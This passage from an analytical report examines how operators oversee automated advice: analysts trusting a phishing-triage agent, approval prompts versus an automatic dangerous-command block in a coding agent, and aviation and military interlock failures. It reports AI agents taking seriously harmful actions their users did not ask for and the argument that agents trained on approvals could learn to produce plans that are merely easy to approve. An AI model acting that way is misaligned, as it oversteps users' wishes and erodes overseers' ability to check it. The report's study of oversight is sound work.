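| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | 48% | 54% |

About 26 of the 56 informed analysts missed the attack that the agent had marked harmless, compared with about nine of the 52 in the control group. Most of the control group recognised the attack from the email itself, so the informed analysts had the evidence they needed to reject the agent's verdict.

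False "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept them uncritically. The trial gives limited support for this conclusion, because nearly half of the control group misjudged the same emails without any advice, and the sample was too small to rule out an increase in misjudgements of up to about 25 percentage points.

Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so the trial also cannot show whether people become more careful after catching a mistake. The order of the emails may explain part of the gap for missed attacks, because the informed group reached the wrongly cleared attack only after all the emails marked malicious. A comparison with the blind group could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono compares these errors only with the control group's.

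The verdicts still helped overall. The informed group judged about 21 of the 25 emails correctly and the control group about 17. Almost all of the improvement was on harmless emails, and both groups caught about four in five attacks.

#### Closing the harmless reports automatically

Microsoft's product already closes the reports that the agent judges harmless without showing them to an analyst, which is a form of takeover. Bono recommends this arrangement because analysts mostly agree with these verdicts. Bono combines the agent's results with the analysts' to estimate that the arrangement lets analysts find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if the agent makes no errors, and five times as many if it is as accurate as it was in the trial.

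Bono works for Microsoft, and the recommendation supports the way the company's product already operates. The same figures can also support keeping human review, because analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks. If the agent misses one attack in five, ending human review would cut the share of attacks caught from about 81% to 70%.

Suppose that staff report 1,000 emails, 120 of them attacks, and that the agent marks 880 as harmless, including 24 of the attacks. At the trial's pace of just under two minutes an email, reviewing all 880 would take about 26 hours and catch 13 of the 24. Two hours of work for each attack caught may be too much for most phishing emails, but it is worthwhile if one of them would have captured an administrator's password.

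Hiding the verdict from the reviewers would probably raise the number of malicious emails they catch to about 20. But analysts who saw no verdict also misjudged 35% of the harmless emails, which would mean about 300 false alarms. A team could limit both problems by using hidden-verdict reviews only for emails sent to people whose accounts could do the most damage, though Bono did not test this.

### Explanations and first judgements

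If analysts accept wrong verdicts because they don't examine the evidence, better access to it might help. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this on a task that belongs to both remote piloting and cyber defence, judging whether someone is attacking a drone's network.

The study's 57 participants reviewed 20 alerts on which detection software had given a verdict, and six of the verdicts were wrong. Participants recorded a judgement before and after using one of three displays. One showed only the verdict. Another was a dashboard that also showed the evidence behind the verdict, such as the measurements that had influenced it most. In the third, a chatbot answered questions about the same evidence. The software's confidence was sometimes high for wrong verdicts and low for correct ones, so participants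 could not judge a verdict by confidence alone.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final judgement agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final judgement was correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Someone who accepted all of the software's verdicts would have been right 70% of the time. The explanations therefore seem to have raised accuracy mostly by getting people to agree more often with software that was usually right, while making them worse at resisting its errors. That would be a bad tradeoff where one wrong verdict can do more harm than many right ones prevent.

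The result also bears on prompts that ask operators to commit to an answer first, because all the participants had done so. Those with the chatbot still gave up a correct answer about nine times in ten when the software contradicted it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdict easier to accept. They propose adding cognitive forcing functions but did not test any.

The participants were not serving operators. They were required to have experience with AI or machine learning, but not with drones or network defence, and they reviewed past incidents rather than live attacks. Each group had only 19 people, and each person had at most six chances to keep a correct judgement against a wrong verdict, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

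### What security staff report

Staff in security operations centres (SOCs) also worry about over-reliance on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 analysts, engineers, managers and other SOC staff at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance highest among five risks of using language models. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

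They blamed inexperience, tiredness, time pressure and the persuasive way models present wrong answers. They also said that analysts feel less accountable when a machine shares the decision, which Skitka linked to commission errors. One manager said that staff skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed it should make.

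Most interviewees wanted a person to verify the output before it takes effect. At one SOC, at least two people must approve an automated response plan before anyone can use it. Interviewees also suggested training staff, using a second model to check the first, and displaying the model's reasoning and sources. One engineer doubted that such a display would help, because a model can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer. The chatbot results are consistent with this concern.

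Many of the technical safeguards were still only ideas. Almost everyone mentioned retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant records before answering, but only one person reported using it. Such records could keep a model from making some errors. For example, one manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the organisation's normal routines.

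A majority thought models should err towards false alarms and leave people to dismiss them. In Microsoft's trial, however, about half the analysts failed to dismiss a false alarm, whether or not they had seen the agent's verdict. More false alarms would also encourage habituation.

Staff disagreed about letting a model act by itself. One analyst thought wrongly locking an account was a minor problem because an administrator could unlock it the next day. Another considered automated action too risky. Both could be right about different actions, depending on how easily each action can be undone.

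These are the opinions of people who already used language models and whom the researchers had asked explicitly about over-reliance. They are better evidence of how checking lapses than of how often this happens.

A SOC can also limit what the tool can do. Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The assistant can look things up but cannot change any system, so a mistaken investigation wastes time without disconnecting anything, though an analyst could still close a genuine alert because of a wrong draft. Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of the closing reports for alerts on which they had used it. Without a controlled comparison, it is impossible to tell from that figure whether their trust was justified or they relied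 on the assistant too much.

### Human approval compared with an automatic block

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most commands. A security team faces the same kind of request when an agent proposes a command for one of its servers, and approving a harmful command is a commission error. Anthropic is now replacing most of Claude Code's approval requests with an automatic check that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run.

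#### How many dangerous commands each caught

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

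The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so requiring both the check and a tester's approval would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second approval adds little, at least when the approver is clicking through routine requests.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, so engineers protecting their own servers might catch more.

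In real use, people approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so this approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of single commands. They may examine plans more closely, but they may also reject safe plans because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

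#### False blocks

The 89% means little without the rate of false blocks, which the August 2026 article does not give. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by employees' agents, or about 40.

The check first runs a fast filter that flags any action that might be dangerous, then a slower stage that reasons about each flagged action. The filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the actions. The slower stage removes most of those false blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. Together, the two stages missed nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

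The false-block rate and the 89% come from different tests, and Anthropic changed the check between the two articles, so the figures may not describe the same version of it. A false block usually does little harm in programming, because the agent looks for another way and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a false block stopped a security team from isolating an infected server, the harm could be much greater.

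Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work longer without interruption, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if people review much more carefully than the testers did.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, the outage cost the affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 5,000 flights.

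CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs on each computer it protects. New versions went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that small files telling the program what suspicious behaviour to look for skipped these stages. The company released 10 to 12 such updates a day, most of them to all customers at once, according to Techstrong.it.

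CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through four steps:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The first rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The test rules did the same.
3. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value for the 21st input.
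4. The program tried to read an input that did not exist and crashed. It was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed with it.

CrowdStrike already had an interlock against faulty files, a program called the Content Validator that checked each file before release. But the validator was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs, so it passed the file. This was a common-cause failure, because the same wrong definition produced the faulty rule and kept the validator from catching it. People then released the file partly because the validator had approved it. CrowdStrike's preliminary review lists "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" among the reasons for the release, along with earlier testing and four successful releases of similar rules.

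CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair the millions that had crashed. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Designers should therefore consider whether an action's effects can be undone, as well as the action itself.

A staged release would probably have contained the damage. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. The fault appeared soon after a computer loaded the file, so a ten-minute wait would probably have revealed it.

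#### What has changed since

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the program check that an input exists before reading it, and added tests that require a specific value in every field. It now releases detection files in stages and monitors the results before expanding each release. Customers can delay the files on their most important machines or keep a particular version. The program can also detect repeated crashes and recover by itself, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025).

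Microsoft now also requires other security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). A Microsoft executive told CRN that dozens of companies had met the new requirements and others were still working on them. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* reports that on 17 November 2026 Microsoft made a platform generally available that lets security software run outside the kernel. A fault there is less likely to crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike argued in 2025 that thorough protection still needs access to the kernel, so some of the risk may remain.

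These changes address the known causes, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they reduce the risk. A period without such an outage would be only weak evidence that they work. At an average rate of one outage a decade, there would be about an 82% chance of two years without one even if nobody had changed anything.

Staged release also protects only against faults in the changes that go through it. In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was gradually introducing a protection against a serious software flaw. According to Cloudflare (2025), its staff then turned off an internal testing tool through a separate system that did not release changes gradually, and traffic failed for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented this outage and an earlier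 one.

However, defensive updates cannot wait long. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's data on exploited flaws for which someone had published a demonstration attack. Attackers used 91% of these flaws within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes. A ten-minute first stage would fit within even the 35-minute case, but a full day at each stage would leave many customers exposed.

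### What nobody has tested

Of the four responses, the block has been tested most directly, in Anthropic's experiment, although the participants were software testers rather than network defenders. The experiment also measured approval requests but did not compare different designs. No public trial seems to have compared prompts among working SOC analysts, or tested a delay or an independent second approval with them. The case for staged execution is based on outages that happened without it. Bono calculated the effects of automatically closing harmless reports, using judgements from analysts who had reviewed every email.

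The gap extends beyond these few studies. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of AI that sorts security alerts and found that only a small share had evidence from real operations. They also rank evidence from vendors below peer-reviewed field studies with analysts. The largest experiments on wrong advice in this field come from two vendors, Microsoft and Anthropic.

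None of these results measures catastrophic loss. The experiments counted misjudged emails and alerts, and dangerous commands that never ran. Anthropic's review of real sessions comes closest, but its category of serious harm includes everything from deleted rows in a working database to irreversible damage across a company.

A block that stops most dangerous commands may not prevent the same share of catastrophes, because some commands do far more damage than others. For example, it could stop 89 of 100 dangerous commands and still let through one that erases a company's only backups.

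## Whether interlocks protect the whole system

An interlock lets some of the most damaging actions through, and it can also create new risks by changing how people work and by interfering with other protections.

### Operators who expect the interlock to catch their mistakes

People sometimes take more risks when they feel better protected, which psychologists call risk compensation. Suppose a security tool gives an analyst 100 wrong recommendations a year. An interlock can catch 90 of them but misses the other 10 because it relies on the same faulty data as the tool. The table shows how many wrong actions get through.

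| | Errors the interlock can catch | Errors it cannot catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock, analyst spots 80% | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Interlock, analyst still spots 80% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Interlock, analyst relaxes and spots 40% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If the analyst relaxes, total errors still fall from 20 to 6, but there are three times as many errors that the interlock cannot catch. These may also be the most likely to spread, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did after passing the company's validator.

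The evidence that people relax comes mainly from driving. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers with automated assistance ignored warnings, reacted more slowly in emergencies and took risks they would otherwise have avoided. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

Operators may have less reason to relax with an interlock than with driver assistance, though, because an interlock acts only when something seems wrong, while driver assistance does much of the driving. In the Georgia Tech experiment with armed ships, participants looked at the control station as much when software steered the aircraft out of danger as when it did not.

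A strict block may also weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of six possible actions available. Accuracy improved only when one action was left, and participants in that group felt less responsible when the drone crashed in the last emergency. Skitka linked a similar feeling to commission errors, but the drone experiment's AI was always right, so the results could not show whether people with less choice would also miss more of its errors.

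### Skills that fade

Automation usually handles the routine cases and leaves the rare, difficult ones to an operator who is now out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Kahn and colleagues report that after the crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled their aircraft, some critics argued that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on automation. One crash is not enough to determine whether they were right, because the crew also faced a confusing flood of alerts, and automation has made flying safer overall.

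Operators probably lose more skill the more often the interlock acts. A system that pulls a fighter out of a dive once in a pilot's career takes away almost no practice. One that silently corrects an analyst every day also hides mistakes the analyst could have learned from, so it should show what was wrong.

#### The argument that overseeing AI degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's point to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Their argument has four steps:

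1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. Extended use of AI weakens these abilities, because people practise them less and mostly approve routine requests.
3. Oversight therefore makes people worse at oversight.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which weakens oversight further.

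The evidence cited for the second step includes research on lost skills and reduced vigilance among people who use automation. In one cited study, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. In another, experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which fits the same pattern.

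This evidence does not prove the third step. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who oversee an agent. Also, someone whose attention fades during a session may recover after a break. To show that oversight causes lasting harm, researchers would have to test overseers' unaided skills over many months and compare the results with those of similar people who did the same work without agents. Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and they describe the feedback loop in the fourth step only as "potential".

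They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people need good judgement to use an explanation, which is one of the abilities that fade.

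If the argument is right, short trials will overstate the value of human approval. A second approver who catches most errors in the first week might catch far fewer after a year.

### Conflicting orders: the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been under Zurich air traffic control, flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles.

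Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders. If two equipped aircraft get too close, their computers coordinate orders for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The timeline below combines BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigator, with FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

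| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is to their right, when it is to their left |
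| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

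Each crew was following its own training. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but it also instructed pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with the controller. The Boeing's operator had clearer guidance that TCAS came first.

Maintenance in Zurich had also disabled the visual warning of converging aircraft and the direct telephone line to neighbouring centres. The controller's screen did not show that the visual warning was off. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. An audible alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it. The only controller on duty there was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation.

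The danger of conflicting orders was already known. In January 2001 a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller and ignored a TCAS order to climb, while the other aircraft was descending on its own TCAS order. A last-second dive avoided a collision but seriously injured nine people. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described another case of a controller contradicting TCAS. It was still in preparation when the aircraft collided over Überlingen.

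#### What changed afterwards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, strengthened its rules on following TCAS orders and never manoeuvring against them, with effect from 27 November 2003. Engineers also changed the software so that it could reverse its orders in more situations where both aircraft were climbing or descending together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) says a change to the reversal logic was proposed in 2004, and the new version appeared in June 2008.

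The rules are now clearer, but crews still don't always follow them. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 TCAS orders. FlightGlobal reports that, in an earlier edition, crews were complying with only 38% of orders after eight seconds and moving in the opposite direction in 33% of cases.

Eight seconds is a strict test, because a pilot is expected to take up to five seconds to react and the aircraft then needs time to change course. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's going on up there?* that compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but crews were still not flying almost a third of the orders correctly. They did not examine why, but they found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when crews complied, so TCAS is useful despite the conflict it can create.

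A drone interlock could cause a similar conflict if it made the aircraft climb while a controller was telling the pilot to descend. On a network, one tool might keep reconnecting a server that another tool keeps isolating.

### Bypasses that become routine

A bypass that causes no harm soon seems normal. Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich, but one usually rested when traffic was light. The BFU found that managers had known about this and tolerated it for years.

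Some aircraft also fly with TCAS set to warn of traffic but not to give orders to climb or descend. Drozdowski (2020), in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*, counted an average of about 50 flights a day in this setting over two weeks in busy European airspace. Some crews may have selected it by mistake, so the figure does not measure deliberate bypassing. These flights are a small share of traffic, but each one lacks protection that other crews and controllers may assume it has.

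Frequent bypassing can also mean that the interlock is badly designed. If drone pilots keep switching off a terrain warning that sounds on every normal landing, punishing them will not improve the warning. An organisation should find out why people bypass an interlock before making it harder to do so.

### Interventions that an attacker provokes

An attacker can use an interlock to stop legitimate work. Many networks lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker who knows a security team's usernames may be able to lock out the whole team without breaking in. Similarly, if a team can disconnect only 20 computers an hour, an attacker could set off alerts on 20 unimportant ones, wait for analysts to disconnect them, and then attack a server that the team can no longer isolate.

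Drones offer a probable real example. In 2016, satellite-navigation receivers near the Kremlin began to show their location as Vnukovo airport, many kilometres away. A common explanation is that the Russian authorities broadcast false signals to make consumer drones respond as if they had entered restricted airspace around an airport. If so, the authorities were using the drones' own safety block to stop them.

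TCAS may also be vulnerable. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that false radio signals could make non-existent aircraft appear on TCAS displays and might trigger orders to climb or descend. The attack worked in a laboratory, but CISA thought it unlikely elsewhere. There is little public evidence of attackers deliberately triggering interlocks in drone operations or security operations centres, so it is hard to estimate how often this happens. Requiring two independent signals before an interlock intervenes makes such attacks harder, but may also cause it to miss real errors.

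### Faster work and more cases

An interlock may encourage a team to work faster. Suppose a team takes 1,000 actions a week and 2% are wrong. An interlock halves the error rate to 1%, but the team then feels safe enough to take 3,000 actions a week. Wrong actions rise from 20 to 30 a week.

The same growth can overwhelm human checks. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, and people then validate the targets. At five minutes each, 12,000 checks would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. The article warns that tired staff may approve targets they cannot meaningfully review, but it is an opinion piece and gives no error rates.

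Identifying a target is also different from attacking it. If Ukraine has weapons for only a few hundred of those targets, operators may be able to check each one carefully before striking it. But during a mass drone attack, checking every interception could cause more deaths than it prevents, so Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each one.

### How the Army and Navy handled automated advice

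The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis system are useful to compare because they have similar levels of automation. In both, operators can identify aircraft themselves, let the computer identify them, or let the computer fire unless a person intervenes.

Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and that critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. In the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The first aircraft was the British Tornado. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

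The Army already knew that Patriot often failed to identify aircraft. Exercises had shown "too many points of failure", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, was "puzzled" that the problem had never been robustly fixed.

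The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, and the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy, according to SpaceNews. But in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Requiring human approval adds little protection if operators have been trained to trust the computer.

The Navy gave more weight to human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending.

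The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake to the Patriot crews by rejecting a correct cue. An interlock that compared the crew's report with the recorded track could have detected the contradiction, but one designed only to make operators doubt the computer might have made things worse.

These cases cannot show which service had the safer approach. Ships and ground batteries face different threats, and nobody has published how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system handled correctly.

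### Whether added protections make accidents more likely

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads rapidly to the next, with little time or slack to stop it.

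In such a system, a safety device is one more part that can fail or interact with the others. One of Perrow's examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Überlingen partly supports Perrow, because TCAS gave the Tupolev's crew a second set of orders and they had too little time to resolve the conflict. But the collision could have been foreseen, because the near-collision in Japan had involved the same conflict and managers knew about the staffing in Zurich.

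#### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that did dangerous, complex work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes and letting the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, whatever their rank, just as even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt a landing.

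However, these researchers chose organisations with good records and had no comparison group, so they could not show that less successful organisations lacked the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's control of nuclear weapons and found many close calls, which fitted Perrow's theory better.

Good habits are also harder to establish than a policy. The company that ran air traffic control in Zurich adopted a new safety policy in October 2001 but was still putting it into practice when the aircraft collided eight months later.

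#### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, for example, investigators found no fault in either aircraft's TCAS, and both crews followed their airlines' procedures.

In Leveson's view, safety depends on controlling how the parts interact. An analyst would draw the controller and TCAS as two sources of commands to the same crew, then ask which takes priority and whether each receives information about the other. In 2002 the crews had no shared rule on priority, and the controller received no automatic notice of TCAS orders. Both problems had practical remedies, so Leveson's approach is more hopeful than Perrow's.

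However, the right diagram is easier to draw after an accident, and an analyst may still miss the interaction that causes the next one. There also seems to be no controlled evidence that organisations using the method have fewer disasters. Perrow's argument is a good reason to check what a new interlock could disrupt, but the TCAS data do not suggest that added protections generally do more harm than good.

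### What an organisation has to change

Controlled evidence for organisational changes is scarce, but the accidents and research suggest several:

- Decide in advance which command takes priority. List every person and system that can command the same aircraft or server, and teach all operators the same rule.
- Treat a disabled protection as a hazard. After Überlingen, BFU recommended that controllers' workstations show when the conflict warning is unavailable. It also called for maintenance procedures that set out the effects on operations and the available backups.
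- Limit the work to what people can check. If reviewers can properly examine 200 proposed strikes a day, the next one should wait. In urgent defence, where waiting is dangerous, the organisation should decide beforehand what the automation may do alone.
- Keep operators in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks. Drone pilots could also practise in a simulator with the interlock switched off.
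- Remove incentives to approve. A reviewer should not benefit from approving an action or have a target for the number of cases closed.
- Act on near misses. The stronger ICAO rules took effect almost three years after the near-collision in Japan, and 17 months after the collision over Überlingen.

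## Estimating the remaining risk and testing the interlock

A designer can estimate how many harmful actions an interlock will fail to stop and how many good ones it will interrupt. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to measure because wrong advice is rare and operators may behave differently when they suspect a test.

### The harmful actions that remain

Suppose a tool makes *N* recommendations a year and a share *q* of them are dangerously wrong. If there is no interlock and operators follow a wrong recommendation with probability *a*, they take *Nqa* harmful actions a year.

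The interlock prevents a harmful action only if it fires, with probability *d*, and firing stops the action, with probability *s*. A block that nobody can override has an *s* of 1, while a prompt that operators usually dismiss has a low one. The interlock therefore stops a share *ds* of the harmful actions and leaves

*Nqa*(1 − *ds*)

The other *N*(1 − *q*) recommendations are sound. If operators follow these with probability *a*₀, and the interlock wrongly fires on a share *f* of the resulting actions, the number of false interventions is

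*N*(1 − *q*)*a*₀*f*

In a hypothetical example, a security tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong (*q* = 0.001). Analysts follow half of the wrong recommendations (*a* = 0.5) and 95% of the correct ones (*a*₀ = 0.95). The interlock fires on 90% of the wrong actions (*d* = 0.9) and 2% of the correct ones (*f* = 0.02).

| | Calculation | Harmful actions a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
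|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | 10 × 0.5 | 5 | 99% |
| Weak prompt (*s* = 0.3) | 5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) | 3.65 | 97% |
| Perfect block (*s* = 1) | 5 × (1 − 0.9) | 0.5 | 39% |
| Perfect block, but 30% of errors also blind it | 5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) | 1.85 | 84% |
| The same, and analysts follow 80% of wrong advice | 8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) | 2.96 | 95% |

The fourth row adds a common-cause failure. The block still catches 90% of the errors it can detect, but those are now only 70% of the total, so the remaining harm nearly quadruples. In the last row, analysts also check less because they expect the block to protect them. The block then cuts harmful actions by only 41%, much less than a reader would expect from its 90% catch rate.

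A weak prompt could even be worse than having no prompt. If it made analysts follow 80% of wrong advice, they would take 5.84 harmful actions a year, compared with five without it. In this example, the prompt increases the number of harmful actions once analysts follow more than about 68% of wrong advice.

The value of *d* should be estimated from wrong actions that operators try to take, because the interlock and the operator may both catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. If the interlock catches 90% of all errors but only 70% of those that analysts follow, the perfect block leaves 1.5 harmful actions instead of 0.5. The gap was small in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, where the automatic check blocked 89% of all commands and about 88% of those the testers approved.

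### When a block costs more than it saves

The interlock in the example makes about 190 false interventions a year and 4.5 justified ones, so an analyst who assumes every intervention is false will be right about 98% of the time.

Let *H* be the average harm from a harmful action and *L* the average loss from a false intervention. A perfect block is worth having if

*NqadH* > *N*(1 − *q*)*a*₀*fL*

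With the numbers above, *H* has to be more than about 42 times *L*. If 30% of errors also stop the interlock from working, the block prevents 3.15 harmful actions a year and the required ratio rises to 60. If analysts also become less careful, the block prevents about two a year and the required ratio rises to 93.

If wrongly erasing a server creates 100 hours of work and a false block creates two, a ratio of 50, the block saves 450 hours a year and adds 380. With the common-cause failure it saves only 315 hours, so it is no longer worthwhile unless the team can cut the false trigger rate from 2% to below about 1.7%.

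Better advice can also make a block no longer worthwhile. If an update halves the share of dangerous recommendations, the block prevents half as much harm but still makes about 190 false interventions, so *H* has to be 84 times *L* to justify the block. A team should repeat the calculation whenever its advisory tool changes.

For a strike on a wrongly identified building, *H* is so large that a block is worthwhile even with many false interventions, unless those also lead to deaths. The average number of harmful actions can be misleading in such cases. An average of 0.5 a year, which may sound tolerable, means a 39% chance of at least one wrong strike within the year.

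The formula also assumes that the rates are fixed, but an attacker can change them. *Queue & AI (2026)*, on how AI affects workflows with human review, warns that attackers who learn which cases get little review can concentrate their attacks just below the threshold. For example, if an interlock checks only requests to disconnect more than 20 machines, an attacker can provoke false alerts on 19 at a time. Checking a random sample of smaller requests makes this harder. The team should also ask testers who know what triggers the interlock to try to get past it, because a catch rate measured on accidental errors may not hold for errors that an attacker provokes.

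### Planting wrong advice

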